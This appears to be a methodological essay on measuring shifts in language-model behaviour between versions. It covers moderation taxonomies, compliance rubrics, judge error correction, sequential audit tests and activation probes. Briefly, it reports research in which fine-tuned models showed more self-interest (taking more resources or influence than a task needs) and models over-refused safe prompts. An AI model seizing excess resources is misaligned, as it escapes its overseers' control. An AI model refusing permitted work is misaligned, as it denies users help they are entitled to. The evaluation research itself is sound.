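*Moderation*, OpenAI's documentation of its classifier, defines the category "violence" as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, whether or not the writer approves of it. Separate categories cover graphic detail, advice on committing crimes, and such advice when it involves violence or weapons. Bomb-making instructions may therefore fall under the last category without depicting any violence.

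Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* instead has a category for violent crimes that covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" them, so depiction alone does not count. Its categories follow the MLCommons taxonomy. According to *AILuminate*, that taxonomy allows responses to describe violent crimes. It also allows a robber in a story to urge his accomplice on, though the assistant may not urge the user on. Meta puts threats under non-violent crimes.

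Microsoft includes threats and descriptions of weapons in its violence category, and grades texts as safe, low, medium or high. The grade depends on genre, topic and attitude as well as intensity. Graphic scenes in fiction are low if they do not glorify violence. Instructions for hurting someone are medium, as are historical references to genocide that neither endorse nor glorify it. *BingoGuard* (2025), a research project on moderation, also rates such historical references as more severe than literary violence that is not extremely graphic. The average severity of a model's text could therefore rise if the model replaced some gory fiction with sober accounts of genocide.

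For each category, OpenAI reports a score between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not a measure of intensity. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. If one model's stories average 0.6 and another's 0.8, the second model's stories may be no more intense, only easier to classify. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration, so scores from different dates may not be comparable.

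The schemes agree more closely on sexual content. OpenAI's category covers material meant to arouse and excludes sex education and wellness, while Meta's covers erotica. *AILuminate* rules out pornography and erotic chat but accepts neutral, clinical descriptions of sex. It also calls sexual content a contextual hazard, because the ability to write it may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in another. The guidelines in *AEGIS* (2024), another moderation project, exclude medical and educational material too, but they include implicit sexual behaviour. A love scene that implies sex without describing it might therefore count under *AEGIS* but not under Meta's definition.

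### Hard cases

A history textbook might contain the sentence "At dawn the soldiers surrounded the village and shot some two hundred people, most of them women and children." The sentence is violent under OpenAI's definition because it depicts death, but acceptable under Meta's because it does not enable, encourage or endorse a crime. Microsoft's documentation supports either a safe or a medium severity rating, since it lists history among the safe contexts but rates a reference to a genocide or a known mass shooting as medium.

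The table applies the three definitions to this text and three others. The entries follow from the written definitions, and the trained classifiers may give different results.

| Text | OpenAI: depicts violence, or is meant to arouse | Meta: promotes violent crime, or is erotica | Microsoft: severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of a massacre | Yes | No | Safe or medium |
| Medical answer about pain during sex | No | No | Safe or low |
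| "I can't help you poison your neighbour" | No, but at risk of a flag | No | Low |
| Crime story that ends as the killer draws a knife | Borderline | No | Low |

The medical answer is the easiest case because every scheme makes an exception for such texts. Microsoft's exception is slightly unclear, since its scheme lists medicine under "safe" and medical diagnoses under "low". The refusal names a violent act but doesn't depict one. OpenAI warns that a refusal can still be flagged if it discusses harmful content, which matters when comparing models that refuse at different rates.

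The crime story counts as violent only if the definition includes implied killings as well as depicted ones. A researcher measuring how dark a model's fiction is would probably include them, whereas one measuring gore would not. The story's compliance is a separate matter and depends on the request. It complies fully with a request for a crime story, but only partly with a request for the murder scene itself.

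### When does a response comply?

A response can also agree to help and then provide nothing useful. Asked how to pick a lock, a model might reply: "Sure! Lock picking takes patience, and every lock is different." *XSTest* counts any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate or irrelevant. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, counts a response as fulfilment only if it contains substantial content that directly assists with the request. It therefore classifies an affirmative reply without such content as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by real help as fulfilment. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses four grades, depending on whether the response provides none of what the user asked for, an alternative, part of it or all of it.

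| Reply to "How do I pick a lock?" | *XSTest* | *SORRY-Bench* | *Refusal-Gated Decoding* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure!", then remarks about patience | Full compliance | Refusal | None or alternative |
| "I shouldn't help with this", then working instructions | Partial refusal | Fulfilment | Full |
| Advice to call a locksmith | Full refusal | Refusal | Alternative |

If training replaced flat refusals with the empty reply in the first row, compliance would rise from 0% to 100% under the XSTest rubric and stay at 0% under the SORRY-Bench rubric. If training instead replaced them with advice to call a locksmith, compliance would stay at 0% under both rubrics, but the grade on the four-grade scale would change.

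Both older rubrics remain in use. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adopts the three XSTest classes, and *RAS* (2026) uses the SORRY-Bench judge, whose instructions don't count relevant content as compliance if it cannot directly resolve the request. Each rubric suits its benchmark's purpose. XSTest measures whether a model is too quick to refuse, so even a clumsy attempt at an answer shows that it was willing. SORRY-Bench concerns unsafe requests, where a vague answer gives the user little help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, calls vague answers partial compliance because they create an illusion of compliance without an explicit refusal, but it still counts them as a form of refusal.

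Willingness and usefulness are different things, and some scores combine them. The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies to reasoning models, rates a response for refusal, specificity and convincingness. The overall score is

(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

with refusal equal to 0 or 1 and the other two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and any other response is scored by its quality. If a model refuses half of all requests and its other answers average 0.4, the mean score is 0.20. Training that improves those answers to 0.8 doubles the mean to 0.40, although the model is no more willing than before. Since post-training often changes knowledge and fluency as well as refusals, it is safer to report the components. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) rates unwarranted refusal,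 helpfulness and completeness separately before it computes a rate of "Useful Compliance", which requires a response to be both non-refusing and substantively useful.

Some responses neither comply nor refuse. A base model may answer a question with more questions, and a badly trained model may produce gibberish. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) has a third label, "unclear", for empty, off-topic and unintelligible responses. The reasoning model s1.1's apparent refusals in Kini and colleagues' ethics test were probably formatting failures, so such a label would have suited them.

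### How refusals hide violence

Compliance and violence are separate axes, but a model's scores on them move together. A refusal usually contains no violence, so a model that refuses more requests for violent stories also writes less violence, even if its stories stay exactly the same. The total can be split as follows:

P(violent) = P(complies) × P(violent | complies) + P(refuses) × P(violent | refuses)

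This example assumes that refusals contain no violence, so the last term is zero. Suppose a model fulfills 60% of requests for crime stories before training, and half of those stories are violent. Then 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of all responses are violent. After training, it fulfills 90% of the requests and 40% of the stories are violent, which gives 0.90 × 0.40 = 36%. The share of responses that are violent rose by 6 percentage points, even though the share of stories that are violent fell by 10.

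The contribution of compliance to the rise depends on which change is counted first. If compliance rises first, it adds 15 points, because half of the extra stories are violent, and the milder stories then remove 9. In the other order, the milder stories remove 6 points and the rise in compliance then adds 12. Averaging the two orders gives +13.5 points for compliance and −7.5 for milder stories, which add up to the observed rise of 6 points.

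The assumption about refusals can change the result. If a judge flags 20% of refusals because they name the violent act, the measured share of violent text is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 38% before training and 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 38% after. The fall in refusals from 40% to 10% hides the rise in violent text from 30% to 36%. Anyone comparing violence across models with different refusal rates should therefore check how the judge scores refusals.

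A fall in violence per story also doesn't prove that the model writes more gently. It now meets requests that it used to refuse, and those may call for different stories. Suppose that before training the model met 60 of 100 requests, and 30 of the 60 stories (50%) were violent. After training, it still writes 30 violent stories for those 60 requests, but it also accepts 30 more requests, 6 of which lead to violent stories. The total is then 36 out of 90, or 40%, as in the example. The model treats the old requests as it did before, and violence per story fell only because the new requests were milder.

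If all 30 newly accepted requests led to violent stories, only 6 violent stories would have come from the old requests, and the rate of violence on those would have fallen from 50% to 10%. If none of the new requests did, the rate on the old ones would have risen to 60%. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the two overall rates alone, but can by comparing the models on the requests that both accept.

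The same problem affects claims that a model has become safer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) notes that a model could score as less harmful because it refuses more requests indiscriminately, so it measures refusals separately on the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest. A model fine-tuned on a fixed refusal declined 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. A harmfulness score alone would not have shown how rarely it refused safe prompts.

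### Whose definitions?

One objection to concept axes is that they encode the norms of the people who wrote them. Calling a history of a massacre violent, or a frank answer about sex unsafe, is partly a judgement about what people should read. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates three reasons annotators disagree: they fail to follow the instructions, the policy is ambiguous, or they hold different values. Its example of the third is disagreement over whether informational responses about sexual behaviour are safe. Better instructions can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement, but when annotators hold different values, the instructions only determine whose view is applied.

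The choice of definition can greatly change the results. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts, including terrorism and hate speech. They also paraphrased some definitions without changing their rules, to separate the effect of the definition from that of its wording. Switching definitions changed 3% to 54% of the labels on average, and paraphrasing changed 1% to 15%. These ranges exclude one model's results on fake news, where it gave whole batches of texts the same label. The share of texts that counted as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0%.

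The protest, assassination and terrorism texts included borderline cases by design, which probably increased the differences. Hate speech had the smallest differences, 3% to 5%, but at most 3.3% of those texts counted as hate speech under any definition, so there was little room for disagreement.

More detailed definitions make labels more consistent, but not neutral. Berlin and Swanda wrote specifications with rulings on edge cases, using more than 300 lines for harassment alone. On real ChatGPT conversations, this cut disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per thousand. Some of the reduction may come from labelling less text as harassment. The specification excludes fiction without a real target, among other things, and as few as 16 positive cases remained in the sample. Someone who thinks such fiction can be harassment would consider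 the new labels wrong even where the models agree on them.

A better reply to the objection is to measure the shift under several definitions and report each result. Suppose that a broad definition of violence includes everything in a narrow one, plus a set of disputed texts such as histories of massacres. Then

shift under the broad definition = shift under the narrow definition + change in the share of disputed texts

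If the disputed texts are equally common before and after training, the two definitions give the same shift, even if they differ widely on how violent each model is. Any difference between the shifts comes from the disputed texts. A model that writes more crime fiction and gives fewer instructions for attacks may become more violent under OpenAI's definition and less violent under Meta's. Readers can use the definition that fits their concern. If the shift has the same direction under every definition, they can tell which way the model moved without settling the dispute.

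*Bielik Guard* (2026) evaluated classifiers by having human raters label every text that any of them had flagged, applying each classifier's own definition in turn. The raters did not label texts that no classifier had flagged, so the evaluation could not show how much harmful material all the classifiers had missed. A concept shift confined to texts that every classifier misses would also go unnoticed.

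Using several definitions helps only as far as they represent different views. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of moderation models, notes that safety policies vary across cultures and applications. But the published schemes borrow from one another. Meta's categories, for example, come from MLCommons, so agreement between those two adds little evidence. Most of the schemes also exist to filter harmful material, and a novelist or a sex educator might classify the same texts quite differently.

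## Measuring concept shifts in generated text

Once researchers have defined a concept, they can measure a shift by giving two models the same prompts, scoring the responses and comparing the scores. The position paper *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change that exceeds a chosen threshold on a chosen metric. In its example, three successive versions of a medical assistant tell users to call for immediate help in 85%, 90% and 20% of urgent cases. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the fall from 90% to 20% is a shift.

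Under this definition, researchers must state how large a change would matter, but the definition treats the measured rates as exact. If each version had answered 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 85% to 90% would run from about −4 to +14 points, so the data could not show whether the change had passed the 10-point threshold. The threshold also has to suit the concept. If violence rose from 1% to 3% of replies to ordinary requests, it would have tripled, but the 2-point rise would be far below the threshold.

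### Choosing prompts

Measuring violence requires prompts that could lead to it, such as requests for crime stories, and neutral prompts, such as requests for recipes. The neutral prompts show whether violence has spread to responses to ordinary requests and how often the judge flags harmless text. The two groups need separate results, because an overall average could hide a change in one of them.

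Averaging over several concepts can hide a shift in the same way. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested how their behaviour changed on other subjects. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. One was self-interest, the tendency to take more resources or influence than a task requires.

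Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two behaviours and reported only the results on the new questions. The largest of several noisy results tends to be inflated by chance. The share of replies without self-interest fell by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 points on the new questions.

### Giving a base model and an assistant the same task

An assistant is trained on input in a chat format, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. A base model has usually had little or no training on those markers, and it may not answer a bare question. One way to compare the two is to use prompts that both can continue, such as the opening of a story. Another is to put the request to the base model in a written dialogue, after a few sample exchanges. The samples should not touch on the concept being measured, since even a few words of refusal made the base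 models that Qi and colleagues tested far less likely to write something harmful.

Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as changing the model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's score from 0.079 to 0.121, close to the 0.123 of Aya-23-35B, a model built for multilingual use.

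Researchers can separate the effect of the model change from the effect of the format by running the assistant in both formats. For example, if 10% of the base model's stories are violent when it receives a written dialogue, and the assistant's rate is 6% with the same input and 3% in its own chat format, then the model change accounts for four points of the drop and the format for three. The assistant's users see the combined seven-point difference.

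Results can also depend on whether a model reasons in writing before it answers, as one of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can do. After training on data that was 75% harmful, the model with reasoning on was about as free of self-interest as a version trained only on correct advice, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. A result therefore applies to a model together with its format, temperature and reasoning setting.

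### Sampling and length

Responses to the same prompt vary, so researchers sample several per prompt at the temperature users would encounter. With one response per prompt, they could still estimate the overall rate of violent responses, but they could not distinguish a prompt that always produces them from one that occasionally does.

Longer responses are more likely to contain any given concept. If every 100 words had an independent 2% chance of containing a violent passage, 2% of 100-word stories and 5.9% of 300-word stories would contain one. A model that had only learned to write longer stories would then seem almost three times as violent.

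A token limit reduces this problem, but it may cut off a crime story before the murder. Richter and colleagues stopped most of their responses at 100 new tokens. A better approach is to allow full responses and report the raw rate, which describes what users receive, then compare responses of similar length to see how much of the shift remains.

Missing responses should be counted separately. In Kaplan's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B sometimes used its whole token allowance on reasoning and never gave an answer. The original model almost never did this, but the version trained on correct advice did it at least once on 30% of the questions, and the version trained on harmful advice on 40%. Leaving these cases out without reporting them could bias the comparison, because the prompts on which the model runs out of tokens may not be typical.

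### Scoring blind and comparing prompt by prompt

Before scoring, researchers remove the models' names and shuffle the responses together, so that the judge's scores are not biased towards the model expected to be safer. This blinding is imperfect because a phrase like "As an AI" may still reveal that an assistant wrote the response. The same version of the judge should score both models' responses.

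Comparing a model with itself is a simple check on the whole procedure. Kaplan had each of 40 model configurations answer every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Readings of an unchanged model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points. Without such a check, a researcher could easily mistake a 3-point difference for a concept shift.

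*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends comparing two models question by question. For each prompt, the difference is the changed model's share of violent responses minus the reference model's. The shift is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The 95% interval is the shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

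For example, suppose both models give ten responses to each of 200 prompts. If the per-prompt differences average 4 points with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√200 = 1.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 6.8. Comparing only the two overall averages would add the variation between prompts to the uncertainty. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the standard error would be √(2 × 30²/200) = 3 points. The interval would then run from −1.9 to 9.9, and the same data would look inconclusive because the interval includes zero.

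A finding of no shift also needs an interval. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the model trained on 75% harmful data, with reasoning on, that range was ±3 points, so readers can decide whether a 3-point shift would matter to them.

### When the average stays the same

On a graded scale, the average may stay the same even when the extremes change. For example, before training, 80% of a model's stories might score 0.2 for violence and 20% might score 0.4. Afterwards, 90% might score 0.16 and 10% might score 0.96. The average is 0.24 both times, but one story in ten is now extremely violent. This could happen if training made ordinary stories milder and also led the model to accept a few requests for gore that it used to refuse.

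Adding the standard deviation does not fully solve the problem. Richter and colleagues show two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, only one of which has any scores in the region they label unsafe. The share of responses above one or two high cut-offs, chosen before seeing the data, is more informative. However, such responses are rare, so measuring their share takes a large sample.

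### How many responses?

Two conventions determine the sample size. A test at the 5% level reports a difference in 5% of cases in which none exists. A power of 80% means that the test finds a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. With true rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent responses needed from each model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

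where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140.

| Rate before | Rate after | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,050 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many responses. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference also takes far more responses when 20% of responses are violent than when 2% are, because the number of violent responses varies more from sample to sample at the higher rate.

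These figures assume independent responses, but ten responses to one prompt are not independent. Treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. In Kaplan's data, answers to paraphrases of the same question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of responses needed from 1,140 to as many as 3,420. He notes that a well-known test of misaligned behaviour has only eight questions. Even a large number of responses to those eight would provide little evidence of how a model would answer other questions.

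### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of violent texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-violent texts that it passes. If the true rate of violence is π, the judge reports

reported rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, a true rate of violent texts of 1% is reported as 0.9 × 1% + 3% × 99% = 3.9%, and a true rate of 3% is reported as 5.6%. Tripling the true rate therefore raises the reported rate by less than half. At the lower rate, over three quarters of the flagged texts aren't violent.

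Solving the equation for π gives the correction:

π = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and derives a confidence interval. The paper estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of texts that people and the judge have both labelled.

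For a rare concept, the uncertainty about specificity matters most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic numbers from another task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). But with three errors in 94, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The false-positive rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which is a wider range than the rise from 1% to 3%.

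Fortunately, a shift is easier to estimate than a level. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other removes the constant part of the false positives:

true shift = reported shift / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, dividing the reported shift of 1.74 points by the denominator of 0.87 gives 2 points. With 2,340 responses from each model and a calibration set of 200 non-violent and 100 violent texts, the corrected rate of 3% would have an interval from about 0% to 6%, and the shift would have an interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

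The judge's errors still increase the number of responses needed to detect a rise from 1% to 3% with 80% power, from about 770 per model with a perfect judge to 2,340. Kaplan found that his judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. But he measured the judge's share by scoring the same replies twice, which detects inconsistent scoring but misses mistakes the judge makes both times.

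### Do judges share the models' biases?

Many judges are themselves language models, trained on text similar to that used for the models they score, and sometimes by the same company. They may overlook the same things as those models, or prefer writing that resembles their own. Kaplan replies that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same for both models, unless the judge misses the change entirely. The arithmetic above supports him, except that the measured shift is still only 0.87 times the true shift. His argument fails if the judge's error rates differ between text written before and after post-training.

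Refusals could easily cause such a change. For example, the true rate of violence might fall from 3% to 1% because the model refuses more often, with refusals that name the violent act. If these refusals lower the judge's specificity from 97% to 94%, the reported rate rises from 5.6% to 6.8% even though the true rate fell. Using the correction formula with a single specificity would make this false increase slightly larger.

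Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction that assumed equal error rates widened this false gap to 33 points. The intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

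This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Mistral Large scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting for each model separately removed the confident error but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size at 15 points.

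The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also underrated Gemma, even though it belongs to the same family. So a judge's bias towards its own family can't explain this error, and using a judge from another family did not prevent it. The result also weakens a common form of validation, checking that two judges agree. Kaplan had a second judge from a different family score 600 replies and found close agreement with the first, but Fiedler's two judges also agreed when both were wrong.

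Judges of violence probably have more stable error rates than judges of biology answers, because grading biology requires knowledge that a judge may lack and recognising a stabbing does not. This still needs to be checked on responses from both models. In Kaplan's check, an AI assistant labelled all 60 replies, but a person labelled only 20. A reported rate of zero also doesn't establish that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, estimates that one judge recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human labels.

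Lee and colleagues assume that the people who supply these labels agree or have a procedure for settling disputes, so a calibration set measures only how well a judge applies one group's definition.

### Testing as the responses come in

The methods so far fix the number of responses in advance. A company that updates its model every week, or a regulator that checks a certified model through its public interface, would rather stop as soon as the evidence is clear. But repeating an ordinary test after every batch creates many chances of a false alarm, and the total risk rises well above 5%. Richter and colleagues designed a test that allows continuous checking, and say they were the first to apply sequential testing to shifts in model behaviour.

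The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the models behave alike. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each prompt goes to both models, and a scorer gives the responses scores *b* and *b*′ between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ turns each score into a number between −½ and ½, and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by

[ 1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′) ] / *e*^ε

where ε is the tolerance. The network then trains on all the scores so far to increase its winnings on later prompts. Because it must bet before it sees the next scores, it can only profit from a difference that persists.

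With ε = 0 and identical score distributions, the two φ terms have the same average, so the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and announce a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the distributions differ and the network learns to exploit the difference, the wealth grows exponentially. At an average growth of 1% per prompt, it takes about 300 prompts to reach 20.

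A positive tolerance ε makes each bet slightly unfavourable, so differences up to ε produce no profit on average. The tolerance limits the largest average gap between φ(*b*) and φ(*b*′) that any permitted network could achieve. For a yes-or-no concept, this gap is at most the difference between the two rates, so a tolerance of 0.05 always permits shifts of up to 5 percentage points and may permit larger ones. For graded scores, the tolerance has no such simple meaning, and Richter and colleagues used a strict value of 0.0038, the distance between Llama3-8B-Instruct and the same model with different sampling settings.

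The toxicity study fine-tuned three assistants on unsafe responses and saved ten versions of each. The models continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. With up to 2,000 prompts and the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least changed versions of Llama3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for models that had changed more. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

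They also trained Llama3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, such as translation and describing code, and toxicity rose each time. At the strict tolerance, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. The test needed only about 100 prompts to tell Llama3's translations from those of Aya-23-8B. The paper's summary that the test needs "hundreds of prompts" is fair for large changes like this one, but "thousands" is more accurate for small changes.

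The guarantee covers only false alarms, and only with respect to the scores. If the scorer errs differently on the two models, the test will eventually report a change even when the behaviour is the same. The tolerance is also hard to set precisely, because the estimated distance between two models kept growing as more data was used to estimate it. The test reports only that the scores differ by more than the tolerance, so a researcher still needs an interval to say by how much.

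Others have since extended the idea. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) combines tests on several streams of data. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses bets to detect whether a provider has secretly replaced a model. When 30% of answers came from a substitute, the test stopped after an average of 28 queries if the substitute was another size of model from the same family, and 68 if it was a different model. When only the temperature changed, the test detected the change within 200 queries in 1% of cases.

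*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) proves that an auditor can stop a sequential test early to report a drop in scores, but not to rule one out. An auditor who wants to establish that no drop will occur within a fixed number of observations can do no better than chance before collecting them all.

### What share of the total change?

One way to connect concept scores to divergence is to measure how much of the total change between two models a concept accounts for. Arnold and Lörch (2025) do this for models during fine-tuning in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. They have a language model score responses on aspects described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and report what percentage of the total change in the distribution of responses each aspect captures.

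Because of the data processing inequality, the divergence between two models' scores can't exceed the divergence between their responses, so the ratio

share = KL(scores under P ‖ scores under Q) / KL(P ‖ Q)

always lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for other divergences that obey the inequality, such as Jensen-Shannon. Compliance captures 100% of the change in the earlier example of the vanished refusals, and none of it in the example where "Sure" and "Certainly" merely swapped places. The share can thus distinguish two changes that look similar as divergences.

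A concept can shift a lot and still account for a small share of the difference between the models. If the model that stopped refusing had also changed its preferences between synonyms, adding 0.05 nats per token over 300 tokens, the total divergence would rise from 3.74 to 18.7 nats. Compliance would then capture only 20% of the change, although it had still risen by 96 points. The share doesn't measure how much the difference between the models matters to users.

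The shares also do not have to add up to 100%. In the lock-picking example, whether a reply opens with "Sorry" captures 99.9% of the divergence at the first token, and whether it opens with "Well" captures 9%. These shares overlap because a reply that opens with one word cannot open with the other. Verbosity and alignment may overlap in the same way if refusals are short.

The scoring scale also affects the result. Merging scores into fewer categories can lower the measured divergence but never raise it, and the same is true of random errors by the judge. A program can count words exactly and return hundreds of values, while a judge of alignment may return a noisy yes or no. Verbosity could then capture a larger share of the divergence than alignment because it is easier to measure finely, so a fair comparison would give both the same number of categories.

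Scoring several aspects together shows how much of the divergence they miss. If ten aspects together capture 40% of it, the other 60% comes from judge errors, differences too fine for the scales, and properties of the text that none of the aspects cover.

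## Measuring concept shifts in a model's activations

A judge scores only the finished text. Researchers can also score a concept in the activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes the text. One published check of this kind takes only 10 to 40 seconds per model and needs no generated responses. Activations might also reveal a change that a particular set of responses doesn't show. But activation scores can differ either because the models wrote different texts or because they represent the same text differently.

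### Activations and concept directions

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each token has a vector, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. The activation at a given token and layer is the token's vector at that layer. It has 1,152 coordinates in Gemma 3 1B and around 4,000 in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A single coordinate rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

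To find a concept direction, they collect texts with the concept and texts without it, run the model on all of them and record the activation **h** at one layer, often at the last token. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

**d** = average of **h** over texts with the concept − average of **h** over texts without it

The score of a new text is **h** · **d** / ‖**d**‖, which measures how far its activation lies along the direction.

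Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and violent texts averaged (4, 5) and other texts (1, 1). The direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activation (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Violent texts score 6.4 on average and the others 1.4, so the new text's score is closer to the non-violent average.

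A different direction may detect the concept better. If the second coordinate also depends on something irrelevant, such as the length of the text, it might have a standard deviation of 4 within each group, compared with 1 for the first coordinate. The groups are then 1.5 standard deviations apart along (0.6, 0.8), but 3 apart along the first coordinate. On the first coordinate, the new text is closer to the violent texts.

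Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for steering. Steering means adding the direction to a model's activations to push its output towards the concept. They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three assistants, ranging from the plain difference between two groups' mean activations to one adjusted for variation within the groups. They compared the directions at the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction could steer better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference in means than the best directions for detection were. A direction that detects violence very well may therefore have less influence on how violently the model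 writes than one that detects it less well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A concept direction requires labelled texts for a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common design:

**z** = TopK( W_enc (**h** − **b**_dec) + **b**_enc )

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

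The first line computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the features that remain. If one of these features responds to injuries and has a strength of 2.1, it adds 2.1 times its direction to the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors **b** to minimise the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. Galichin and colleagues' autoencoders have 65,536 features, of which 100 are active at any token.

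The autoencoder only numbers its features. To label a feature, a program typically collects the passages on which it is most active, and a language model describes what those passages have in common. The public database Neuronpedia has such descriptions for many models. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, retrieved descriptions from Neuronpedia and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into seven groups.

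Errors can enter at each step. A description drawn from the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, and GPT-5.4-mini's input included only the description, so it had no way to detect a wrong one. The groups are broad. Chopra's "Safety" group includes violence, refusal phrasing and legal disclaimers, so more activity in it could mean a model writes more violence or refuses more often. A label describes the feature in the model the autoencoder was trained on. Before using the label to compare two models, a researcher should check on new texts that the feature responds to the same thing in both.

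Counting features is even riskier. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counts features that are active for only one software tool. Instruction tuning raised the count in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model but hardly changed it in the 4-billion-parameter model. The counts were also poor predictors of the effect of steering, and the paper warns against comparing counts from different autoencoders.

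### Who wrote the text, and which model reads it

Suppose a base model and its post-trained version write stories from the same openings, and a researcher then runs both models on both sets of stories. The table gives invented average scores on a violence direction computed in the base model.

| Text written by | Base model reads it | Post-trained model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 2.6 |
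| Post-trained model | 1.5 | 2.3 |

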